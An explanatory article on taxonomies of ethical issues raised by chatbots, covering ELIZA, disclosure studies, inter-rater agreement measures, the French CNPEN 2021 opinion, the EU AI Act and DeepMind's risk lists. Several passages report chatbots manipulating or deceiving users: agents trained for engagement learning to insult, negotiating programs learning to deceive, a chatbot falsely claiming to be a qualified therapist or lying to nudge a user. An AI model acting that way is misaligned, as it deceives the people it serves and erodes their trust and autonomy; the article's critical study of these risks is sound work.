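# Taxonomies of ethical issues raised by conversational agents

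## What these taxonomies classify and how they are tested

A conversational agent is a computer program that holds a dialogue with a person in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Examples include Siri, the help windows on bank websites, general assistants such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. Many people call all of them "chatbots". Since the late 2010s, researchers, ethics committees and companies have drawn up lists of what can go morally wrong when people talk with such programs. France's digital ethics committee published an opinion in 2021, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks from the language models behind the newer chatbots. A taxonomy is a list of this kind with named and defined categories, often in two levels. Some taxonomies serve only as guidance. Researchers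 use others to label chat transcripts and social media posts, or to write survey questions, so it matters whether two people who read the same definition would put the same post in the same category.

### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Its users soon wanted privacy to confide in it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* describes. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and tried the templates attached to the keyword it found. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template with four slots: any words, "you", any words, "me". A second rule puts the contents of the third slot after a stock phrase and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way whether the third slot holds "hate" or "envy".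 When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or reused something the person had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a psychotherapist's manner because patients will accept a therapist who seems to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then credits the partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning. He reported that some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to read far more understanding into a program's output than the program has, often while knowing that it is a program.

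ELIZA and other rule-based agents can print only what their developers' rules provide for. Today's assistants use language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how text tends to continue and that compose each reply on the spot. Because the replies aren't written in advance, nobody has checked them before users see them. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Martinengo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 specialists in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. This difference was a major concern for the specialists, who broadly agreed that health care should stick to rule-based agents for the time being. Many users now take their emotional troubles to general-purpose language models anyway.

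The same specialists sorted agents in 13 ways, including by purpose, appearance, personality (coach, peer or expert) and whether the exchange is a transaction or a relationship. These categories describe systems, while the taxonomies of ethical issues classify what may go wrong with them. The two are connected, because an agent designed for a relationship raises worries that a ticket-booking agent does not.

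### Why a conversation differs from a search

Search engines already raise ethical issues, since someone who types "HIV testing near me" tells a company something that a close friend may not know. Dialogue raises more, first because people ascribe a mind to whatever talks to them. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) defines as the tendency to attribute human-like qualities, emotions, intentions or consciousness to non-humans. Chatbots trigger it with familiar cues, such as taking turns, writing "I" and offering sympathy. In the experiment behind *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched a few minutes of video about language models before rating the models' mental capacities, while others gave ratings without watching a video. Presenting the models as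 companions changed which capacities people attributed to them.

People also tell chatbots more than they tell search engines. A search company has to infer much of what it knows about a user, whereas people who use a chatbot for their mental health describe their struggles and innermost thoughts to the company directly (*A Conditional Companion*, 2026). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in more than 35% of conversation turns where users treated ChatGPT as a companion, against 18% to 20% where they treated it as an advisor or assistant. Users also disclosed personal data more often when ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way (26% of turns) than when it did not (20%). I would be cautious about concluding that human-like behaviour causes disclosure, since a person in distress may both reveal more and draw warmer replies.

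People also disclose personal information when they are not seeking companionship. In job searches and email drafting, more than half of the turns contained personal data, presumably because a cover letter needs a name and a work history. Still, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which human-like traits raised both trust and the disclosure of sensitive information.

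What people tell chatbots may be less protected than they think. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgment. But the confidentiality laws that bind licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots, and the companies that run them have broad access to the conversations. Participants who knew more about these data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful, so a clearer privacy notice would probably not solve the problem.

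Another issue is reliance. A page of search results leaves the reader to choose among sources, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer, as do search engines that now print a generated answer above the links. Weizenbaum saw in 1966 that if a program can so easily create an illusion of understanding, people may also credit it with judgment. The people most at risk may be those who turn to a chatbot because therapy is too expensive, too far away or too shameful, and who have no second opinion when the chatbot endorses a harmful belief.

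### Issues, risks and harms

Ethical issues, risks and harms require different evidence, though writers on the subject often use the three words interchangeably. Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot about an affair. Whether the company wrongs her by keeping the transcript is an ethical issue, even if nobody ever opens the file. The possibility that a hacker will publish the transcript is a risk. If a hacker does publish it and her marriage ends, she has suffered a harm. Arguments about privacy bear on the issue and an estimate of likelihood bears on the risk, but to show a harm, a researcher has to find someone who suffered it.

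Taxonomies also differ in what they sort by. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old that it will be sad if he logs off. A taxonomy organized by the value under threat will file this under autonomy, or perhaps honesty. One organized by what the system does will file it under emotional manipulation. One organized by cause may file it under business models that reward long sessions, and one organized by who is hurt will file it under children. Sorting by cause helps a regulator find someone to hold responsible, while sorting by behavior helps an engineer know what to look for in a model's output. If one list mixes these schemes and includes "autonomy", "manipulation" and "children", the boy's chat fits all three, and coders who may choose only one will disagree even if they read carefully.

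### Coding from the top down and from the bottom up

To count issues in real text, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a set of categories with rules for assigning them. In top-down coding, they set the categories before they read. For example, if the categories were "privacy", "deception" and "dependence", a coder would mark the post "I told it about my divorce and now I get ads for lawyers" as "privacy". In bottom-up coding, they create the categories as they read. A researcher who kept finding posts such as "She's been a stranger since the update" and "They changed him overnight" might create the category "loss of a familiar personality". A coder using the three earlier categories would have had to put these posts under "dependence" or leave them out.

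Top-down coding makes studies easier to compare, but it misses issues that were not foreseen when the list was made. Bottom-up coding can catch those issues, but another team reading the same posts might build different categories. In Martinengo and colleagues' bottom-up analysis of their interviews, two researchers coded the transcripts independently, met regularly and settled disagreements by discussion. This procedure is common and sensible, but it produces one agreed set of codes, and a reader who sees only that set cannot tell how much the two coders initially disagreed.

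### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders judge 100 posts, deciding for each whether it raises a privacy issue.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, so raw agreement is 0.90. This flatters them. Two coders who never read a post, and who each said yes to a random 15%, would both say yes to about 2% of the posts and both say no to about 72%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. With $a$ for raw agreement, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ for the shares of posts to which each coder says yes, and $e$ for the agreement to expect from chance:

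$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e}, \qquad e = \pi_A\pi_B + (1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B)$$

Here $e = 0.15^2 + 0.85^2 = 0.745$, and kappa is $0.155/0.255$, or about 0.61. The coders achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over chance.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected to this picture of chance. Real coders are sure about many items and guess only on some, so lucky agreement can arise only where at least one of them guesses. Gwet treats a guess as a coin toss, which produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from the average share of yes answers, $\pi$. Constant coin-tossing would push that share toward one half; a share far from one half therefore suggests little guessing. The estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, and half of it gives the chance term $\gamma$ in Gwet's coefficient,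 AC1:

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{a-\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

With $\pi = 0.15$, $\gamma$ is 0.255, and AC1 is $0.645/0.745$, or about 0.87.

The two coefficients differ on the same table because they define chance agreement differently. As a category becomes rarer, Cohen's chance term rises toward 1 and Gwet's falls toward 0, so the coefficients diverge. If each coder had said yes to 50 posts, with the same 90 agreements, both chance terms would be 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.80.

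Researchers disagree about whether kappa or AC1 is more trustworthy. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 after describing a case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 0.84 and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was 0.04, which looks absurdly low. However, one evaluator had put all 57 trials under "individual", and the other two had used "community" only four and six times. The evaluators agreed on the common category, but their ratings don't show that they could agree on which trials belonged to the rare one, and the low kappa reflects this.

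Vach and Gerke (2023) show in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that, for coders with equal yes rates, Gwet's chance term equals the *disagreement* expected from independent coders, and that AC1 can be high even when the coders' answers are unrelated. In the privacy example, the two coders who never read a post would score 0 on kappa and about 0.66 on AC1. This is a serious defect when the category of interest is rare, as a particular ethical issue usually is in a large set of ordinary posts. It helps to give the plain counts as well. At least one of the coders who did read the posts saw a privacy issue in 20 of them, and both saw it in only 10 of those.

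Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa. A high score on either coefficient means that coders apply a definition in the same way, but they may still all misread what the people who wrote the posts meant.

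### From category to survey question

Survey researchers face a related problem, because they cannot observe "perceived risk" directly. They call such an idea a construct and measure it with several questions, or items. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues wrote 13 items about chatbot outputs, drawing on Google DeepMind's list of risks and on research into toxic language. A category about misinformation, for instance, became an item on outputs that "disseminate or reproduce false or misleading information". They tried the items on 122 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey-takers, and ran a factor analysis, which groups items based on correlations between answers. If people who worry about insults also tend to worry about threats, those items are grouped into a factor. Each item gets a loading, a number for how closely it follows that factor.

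Factor analysis can thus show that respondents treat several of a taxonomy's categories as one. It seldom settles how many categories respondents distinguish. The 13 risk items, for example, made sense both as a single factor and as three. Factors also do not always reappear with new respondents. Tolsdorf and colleagues tried a published trust questionnaire with four parts and found support for only three, and they discarded a published AI literacy scale altogether. Wording can create a factor as well, since people will answer an item about "profanities" much as they answer one about "swear words". Factor analysis cannot identify a factor for a worry that the survey leaves out. All 13 items concern offensive, unfair or false output, so the answers cannot show how privacy or emotional dependence fits into people's thinking.

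The 122 respondents were balanced between men and women, but that does not make them representative of a whole population. With a representative sample, a researcher can estimate, within a margin of error, what share of a country's adults worry about chatbots and privacy. The estimate still depends on how the question is worded. It also measures worry rather than how often a harm happens, so a common harm that few people have heard of will score low.

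## The French digital ethics committee's opinion of 2021

One of the first lists of ethical issues in chatbots came from computer scientists, most of them at McGill University in Montreal. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) lists six issues: bias, adversarial examples (inputs that cause a model to make mistakes), privacy, safety, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the reproducibility of research. The researchers wrote for developers and ran experiments on three of the issues, using the small neural networks of the time.

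The bias experiment used chatbots trained on Twitter conversations, 3.6% of which an automatic detector had flagged as offensive. When one chatbot composed its replies by random sampling, the detector flagged 4.1% of them. When the same chatbot searched for the most probable reply, the detector flagged only 0.2%. A developer's choice of how a trained chatbot picks its replies therefore changed the rate roughly twentyfold. However, the detector was crude. In a set of technical support chats, it classified "killing a process", an ordinary phrase for closing a program, as hate speech.

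To test adversarial examples, the researchers dropped one letter from "Inside Out is really funny", and a chatbot that had just called the film hilarious no longer described it as funny. To test privacy, they hid ten made-up secrets, each paired with a phrase, among 10,000 exchanges of training data. Typing the phrase retrieved the secret almost every time, though this was harder when the secrets were made of words already in the data.

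The headings overlap. Henderson and colleagues define safe behavior as behavior that has no offensive or harmful effects on the person in the conversation, so a racist reply belongs under safety as well as bias. They file Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racial slurs in 2016, under bias. *Decision-support for the Masses by Enabling Conversations with Open Data* (Srivastava, 2019) presents Tay as a chatbot that users manipulated, and the French committee later used it to show how hard it is to evaluate a chatbot that keeps learning. Srivastava also repeats Henderson and colleagues' list of six issues, but replaces reinforcement learning with explainability. The original list treats the ability to interpret a model's choices as one part of safety.

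Other researchers soon went beyond engineering. Ruane, Birhane and Ventresque (2019) discussed social and ethical considerations in *Conversational AI*, which the French committee cites in calling for ethical scrutiny of both the design and the use of chatbots. In *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*, Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021) grouped the concerns in 87 papers into 15 clusters and sorted these under the OECD's AI principles.

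### Who wrote the opinion and what it contains

On 15 July 2019 the French Prime Minister asked the head of the national bioethics committee to start an inquiry into the ethics of digital technology, beginning with medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents. The National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN, from its French initials) was set up for this work in December 2019. Its 27 members included computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers. On 15 September 2021 the members present voted unanimously for CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021). Most chatbots at the time followed rules written by their developers, but the committee was already worried about language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had launched in 2020.

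The opinion has eight headings on the use of chatbots and five on their design. The committee placed 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions under these headings.

| Heading | Examples of what it covers | Recommendations | Design principles | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | | | | |
| Status | Taking a chatbot for a responsible person | 2 | – | – |
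| Identity | Names, gendered voices, the word "I" | 1 | – | – |
| Mistreatment | Users' insults and how a chatbot should answer | 1 | – | 1 |
| Manipulation | Nudges, lies, virtual influencers | 2 | – | 1 |
| Vulnerable people | Talking toys, medical advice, pupils | 3 | – | 1 |
| Work | Who answers for a chatbot's output in a company | 1 | – | 1 |
| Memory of the dead | Chatbots that imitate dead people | 2 | – | – |
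| Long-term effects | Dependence, changes in language, energy use | 1 | – | 2 |
| **Design** | | | | |
| Ethics by design | Considering values from the start | – | 1 | 1 |
| Bias and non-discrimination | Skewed training data | – | 1 | – |
| Transparency and explainability | Purpose, stored data, reasons for answers | – | 5 | 1 |
| Affective interaction | Detecting and imitating emotions | – | 3 | 1 |
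| Evaluation | Testing systems with unpredictable output | – | – | 2 |

The recommendations are mostly for manufacturers or public authorities, and the design principles are for developers. Most of the "research questions" are requests to study a subject, such as the energy that chatbots consume, and none is phrased as a question.

The committee's headings would make a poor coding scheme, though the committee did not offer them as one. They mix behaviors (manipulation), groups of people (the vulnerable), a setting (work) and a single application (imitating the dead). A companion chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old it will be sad if he logs off could go under manipulation, vulnerable people, long-term effects or affective interaction. A post by someone who told a chatbot about a divorce and now gets ads for lawyers has no obvious place, because privacy has no heading of its own. The committee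 deals with personal data in an annex on consent and in several design principles. It also notes that CNIL, the French data protection authority, published a white paper on voice assistants in 2020.

### The three main tensions

The committee singles out three tensions: the status of chatbots, their imitation of language and emotions, and the public's awareness of what chatbots can do, including manipulate people.

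The opinion's argument about the status of chatbots starts from anthropomorphism, which the committee considers spontaneous and as old as the ancient oracles. Telling users that they are talking to a machine weakens this tendency but does not remove it, since some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even when they know this. For the committee, the serious mistake is to treat the chatbot as responsible for what it says. The committee assigns responsibility to people, dividing it among the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data, and the manufacturer who puts the chatbot on the market.

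The opinion accepts that some chatbots may seem human. A "virtual nurse" may be more useful if patients respond to it somewhat as they would to a nurse, whereas a chatbot that gives out legal information for a public body should not sound like a person. The committee therefore recommends first that manufacturers "limit" personification, with the limits set separately for each application. This is ethically reasonable but hard to apply consistently. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a medical chatbot called Sophia that writes "I am your doctor" has gone too far. The committee itself thinks such phrases can help a chatbot do its job but must not be used to assign it a doctor's competence or responsibility.

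The committee also argues that naming a chatbot can cause ethical tension. To show this, it cites the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, for whom treating a technical object as an individual gives it a kind of dignity. On that view, someone who has named a chatbot might have a moral reason not to erase its memory. The committee does not endorse this conclusion.

The tension over imitation arises because a chatbot uses human language without the experience behind it. Some chatbots also estimate a user's emotions and simulate empathy. The committee stresses that such an estimate is only a probability calculated from data about many people, and that users may respond to simulated empathy with attachment, guilt or misplaced trust. It gives no general verdict, since a "sad" chatbot might deepen one person's depression and relieve another's pain. Instead, it asks developers to apply proportionality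 by detecting or imitating emotions only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires. This test is useful for a bank's help window but weak for a companion chatbot, whose purpose is emotional closeness.

On manipulation, the committee discusses "nudging", the economist Richard Thaler's term for steering people without restricting their options. For example, a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal for a user who has not exercised enough could falsely claim that the restaurant has run out, or it could explain the medical reasons. The committee regards manipulation as morally problematic even when it is useful, and calls for strict limits on it. Yet its main recommendation permits chatbots that influence behavior, provided that the manufacturer informs users and obtains consent that they can withdraw at any time. Informing users may make a nudge ineffective if it works only when people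 do not notice it.

In a more troubling example, a chatbot learns to manipulate users without anyone intending it. Developers often measure a chatbot's success by how long people keep talking to it, and reinforcement learning can then favor whatever prolongs the conversation. The committee warns that if users tend to reply to insults, a chatbot could learn to insult them. Informing the public would not fix this, because the problem is what the developers chose to reward. The committee's short web summary, *Ethical issues of conversational agents*, lists the ability to manipulate, rather than public awareness, as the third main tension. The wording matters in practice because the obvious remedy for poor awareness is information, while manipulation calls for restrictions on manufacturers.

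### Deadbots: from a worry to a recommendation

The chapter on "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the way a dead person spoke or wrote, shows how the committee moves from a category to a recommendation. It describes a young Canadian who used GPT-3 to talk with an imitation of his dead girlfriend. He was most mystified that the chatbot "seemed to perceive emotions". OpenAI later restricted the access of the programmer who had made this possible.

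The committee first asks what deadbots add to the photographs and recordings that already help people remember the dead. In 2018 a Japanese company offered bereaved families a robot with a printed mask of the dead person's face, but the robot used only speech and gestures recorded during the person's life. It was designed to last 49 days, the traditional mourning period in Japan. A deadbot built on a language model, by contrast, composes sentences that the person never said. At most, one can claim that the person *could* have said them, but they still affect the listener.

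CNPEN also raises the issue of consent. A person might agree to a deadbot while alive, or their heirs might agree afterwards. CNPEN doubts that heirs can do so when the law does not let personal data pass from one person to another. French law allows people to leave instructions about keeping or erasing their data after death, but it does not cover digital imitations of them. Since the dead cannot withdraw consent, only the user can decide whether to keep using the deadbot, unless the law restricts it.

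Consent may not be enough to make a deadbot acceptable. Some respondents to the committee's consultation welcomed deadbots as a way to "cheat" death, while others thought that they violated human dignity. The committee admits that dignity is hard to define. In a footnote, it cites a 1995 ruling by the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, that a town could ban "dwarf-tossing" even though the man being thrown had agreed to it and was paid. If dignity can override consent in such a case, a person's agreement before death would not settle whether a deadbot of them is acceptable.

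The committee also fears that deadbots could cause users pain and interfere with mourning. After several lines that sound like the dead person, a deadbot may say something offensive or wholly out of character, and the user may wonder whether it was a mistake or a message.

The committee recommends that the legislator adopt specific rules for deadbots after an extensive public debate. In a second recommendation, it tells developers to respect the dignity of the dead and protect users' mental health, and lists what the rules should cover: consent, the reuse of data, operating time, vocabulary, the chatbot's name and the conditions of use. Most of these items correspond to a step in the committee's argument. For example, the limit on operating time relates to the Japanese robot's 49 days, and the rule on vocabulary addresses the fear of out-of-character remarks. But the committee doesn't propose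 a specific time limit, and it leaves open whether society should ban deadbots altogether.

The opinion's evidence on deadbots consists of a handful of individual cases and products, with no study of people in mourning. This is enough to establish an ethical issue and make a risk plausible, but it does not show that deadbots have harmed mourners or how often mourners find them comforting.

### What the consultation could show

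The committee collected 96 contributions from individuals and groups between July 2020 and January 2021, though its annex on method gives the number as about 100 and the dates as June to October 2020. The questionnaire had twenty themes, each with a short introduction, two or three questions and room for comments. In the example for the theme "free choice", a user asks a chatbot to order a pizza. The chatbot suggests one of the fifteen pizzerias in the neighborhood, perhaps because that pizzeria has a deal with the chatbot's designer. Respondents had to say whether explaining the criteria for the suggestion would solve the ethical problem.

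Respondents to the questionnaire reacted to issues that the committee had chosen and introduced, so their answers cannot show which issues they would have raised unprompted. The committee reorganized the themes afterwards. Trust, conflicts, free choice and surveillance each had a section in the questionnaire, but none has a heading in the opinion.

The committee acknowledges that the answers do not represent the French public. It circulated the questionnaire in French and English to academics and industry in France and abroad, and many of the academic respondents had a background in law or computer science. The committee chose to discuss all the responses in three working sessions rather than analyze them quantitatively, so its reports of polarized opinions or a wide consensus are not based on figures.

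The consultation is still useful as a record of arguments. Some respondents thought that chatbots had to seem human for people to interact with them, while others wanted to ban chatbots from even saying "I". Respondents also disagreed about chatbots' mistakes, lies and emotions. Some saw nothing immoral in insulting a program that understands no more than a refrigerator does. Others replied that insults degrade the person who utters them, and the committee worries that people who get used to demeaning a chatbot may start to demean other people too. The committee avoids the moral question by recommending to manufacturers that their chatbots neither insult users back nor report them to an authority.

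Respondents largely agreed on transparency and on respect for the user's autonomy. They also agreed that ethical judgments depend on what a chatbot is for and who uses it.

Developers thought that a chatbot would inevitably fail to give accurate information in some situations, whereas users regarded mistakes as failures of design. This disagreement is relevant to the committee's list, which has no heading for wrong answers. The committee discusses false statements partly under manipulation, where it considers whether a chatbot can lie, and errors partly under evaluation, where it treats them as an unavoidable result of machine learning. Neither heading clearly covers a user's complaint about bad advice.

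### A later opinion and the duty to disclose

The committee wanted ethical reflection on chatbots to continue over the next three to five years. Seventeen months later, on 20 February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, the minister for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked it for an opinion on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), a press release of 5 July, presents the resulting Opinion 7 as a continuation of the work on chatbots, but the opinion has a wider scope. The English version, *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has sections on copyright, legal liability and the environment, and its recommendations cover governance as well as design and research.

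The recommendation that people must know when they are talking to a machine is the one from 2021 that most clearly matches a legal duty today. French law did not require this in 2021. California had required disclosure since July 2019, but only for chatbots used to sell something or influence a vote. The European Commission had included a broader duty in its draft AI Act of April 2021, five months before the French opinion, so the committee was supporting an idea that had already been proposed.

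That duty is now in Article 50 of the AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of any AI system designed to interact directly with people must ensure that those people are clearly informed they are dealing with AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act during the summer, but not this duty. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a machine-readable way (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), and that deadline has passed. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

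Disclosure addresses only part of the committee's concern about status. It protects someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human employee, but it does little for the young Canadian, who knew that his girlfriend was dead. It also does not require manufacturers to limit personification.

Other recommendations have partial counterparts in the Act. The 2021 draft would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behavior and cause harm, and the harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups. The Act's rules on prohibited practices have applied since 2 February 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A ban on harmful manipulation is much narrower than the committee's demand for consent whenever a manufacturer designs a chatbot to influence behavior. Organizations that use emotion-recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them,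 according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. This rule matches the committee's call for openness about such features, but it does not require developers to first consider whether a chatbot needs them, as the committee asked.

The committee noted in 2021 that the draft EU AI Act classed recruitment systems as high-risk, which would oblige their makers to manage risks, check for bias and provide for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules for employment to 2 December 2027, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, so employers' chatbots will not have to meet them until then.

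## Google DeepMind's lists of risks from language models and assistants

In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), which described 21 risks in six areas and illustrated most of them with an invented dialogue. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato et al., 2022) revised the list for a conference in June 2022. Other researchers have since used the list to write survey questions and to label reports of AI incidents.

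### How the researchers made the list

The 23 authors held workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers to collect risks that had already appeared in language models and to foresee others. They then looked for risks they had missed by reading work in fields such as gender studies and political science, as well as safety tests, civil society reports and news articles. When it announced the 2021 report, DeepMind also credited three papers from the same year, so the list partly synthesizes other people's warnings.

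The researchers considered only the risks of operating a language model. They left out harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also left out risks specific to one application, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, but made one exception, for general conversational agents.

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues call a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models. They call it "anticipated" if there is no evidence yet but it seems likely enough to merit attention.

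The area of discrimination, hate speech and exclusion covers harmful speech that a model picks up from its training data, as when GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Information hazards arise when a model reveals true information that causes harm. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Misinformation harms come from false or poor information given without any intent to mislead. In one invented dialogue, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness and double vision, which can be signs of an aneurysm, and the chatbot attributes them to a hangover.

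Malicious uses are those intended to cause harm, such as mass-producing fake news. Environmental and socioeconomic harms result from wide use, for example when customer service workers end up monitoring a model's answers all day. The remaining area, human-computer interaction, covers harms that come from talking with a machine.

| Area | Observed (2022) | Anticipated (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; norms that exclude people; worse performance for some languages and groups | – |
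| Information hazards | Leaking sensitive information | Correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, such as medical advice | – |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Code for cyberattacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance and unsafe use; exploiting trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception and manipulation |
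| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental cost of operating models | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to benefits |

The 2022 paper gives the total as 21, but its headings list only 20 risks, ten observed and ten anticipated. The 2021 report does list 21. When the researchers revised it, they merged leaks of secrets, such as a security flaw at NASA, with leaks of private data. They also moved advice to act unethically into the entry on material harm and gave manipulation its own entry.

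The label for disinformation also changed from "anticipated" to "observed", and the label for unequal access changed from "observed" to "anticipated". These labels partly reflect a judgment about how much evidence is enough to call a risk observed. New evidence does not fully explain the change for disinformation, since the 2021 report already describes a college student whose GPT-3 blog post reached the top of Hacker News, a technology news site, with few readers noticing that a program had written it.

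### Risks that come from dialogue

In 2021 most conversational agents did not yet run on language models, so the researchers based their reasoning largely on voice assistants and older chatbots. They illustrated overreliance with an invented dialogue, which begins with a user who feels anxious and sad and wants a therapist or a friend. The chatbot answers that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioral therapy.

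Anthropomorphism can lead people to rely on chatbots where this is unsafe. People who hear fluent language may credit a chatbot with empathy, rational reasoning or a stable identity. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, in which users gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots. Like the French committee, Weidinger and colleagues also fear that people will hold the chatbot, rather than its developers, responsible for its output.

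In the dialogue on private information, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that this depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. A company could use the answer to this seemingly harmless question for surveillance or to make an application more addictive. Some people disclose such things because they trust a human-like chatbot as they would trust a person, and others because they know that it is a machine and will not judge them. Telling users that they are talking to AI, as EU law now requires, may correct the first group's misplaced trust but may also reassure the second group, which makes the risk hard to reduce with a notice.

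A chatbot may learn to manipulate people by exploiting biases in their judgment, in pursuit of some other objective. The researchers' main evidence is a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two programs learned by reinforcement to negotiate with each other in ordinary language. They learned to deceive although nobody had designed them to. The experiment shows that training can produce deceptive tactics, but not that the tactics work on people. The 2021 report also compares chatbots with video recommendation systems, some of which have led people to watch excessively. The companion chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old it will be sad if he logs off is an example of this kind of manipulation.

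A product's name, voice or manner can convey stereotypes. In one invented example, an assistant called Jannine answers a man's request for a dinner reservation with "your wish is my command". A study of five South Korean voice assistants found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Users of another product could choose between assistants called Jake, Darnell and Antonio, described as White, Black and Hispanic. The DeepMind researchers suggest voices without a gender, or a choice of many voices.

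The 2022 paper labels the risks in this area inconsistently. It calls the risk of stereotypes "observed", although the evidence comes mostly from voice assistants and other products that did not use language models. The exploitation of trust is labelled "anticipated", even though the paper cites an experiment in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. By the paper's own definition, both risks should probably have been labelled "anticipated".

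For a coder, the area still works better than the French headings. A post by someone who told a chatbot about a divorce and now gets ads for lawyers clearly belongs under private information. But the categories overlap. A chatbot that flatters a user into revealing a secret could go under private information or manipulation, and a submissive female persona could also go under social stereotypes in the area of discrimination.

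### A different list under the same name

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly credits the 2022 paper with six groups of risks: misinformation, malicious use, representation and toxicity, human autonomy and integrity, information and safety, and harm to the economy, society or the environment. These groups come from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which the catalog cites correctly elsewhere.

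The 2023 list was meant instead to sort existing safety tests and show which risks lacked them. Weidinger and colleagues made it by combining earlier taxonomies and did not present it as a new one. It also covers systems that produce images, audio and video.

This list no longer has an area for human-computer interaction. The closest replacement, human autonomy and integrity, covers systems that compromise human agency or get around meaningful human control. Its example is a system that becomes a person's trusted partner and nudges them into unsafe behavior. Manipulation therefore still fits in this area, while stereotyped personas fit better under representation. A chatbot that gets its user to reveal secrets is harder to place, because the short definition of information and safety harms covers systems that leak, reproduce, generate or infer sensitive information.

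Human interaction is also one of three levels at which researchers can test for any risk. To study misinformation, for example, they can measure how often a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in shared media declines. Weidinger and colleagues found few tests at the second and third levels.

The confusion of names matters in practice because a count of "human-computer interaction harms" and a count of "human autonomy and integrity harms" measure different things, even if the studies reporting them both cite "Weidinger et al."

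### Assistants, developers and society

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, deals with what a system does as well as the text it produces. It defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people direct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for them.

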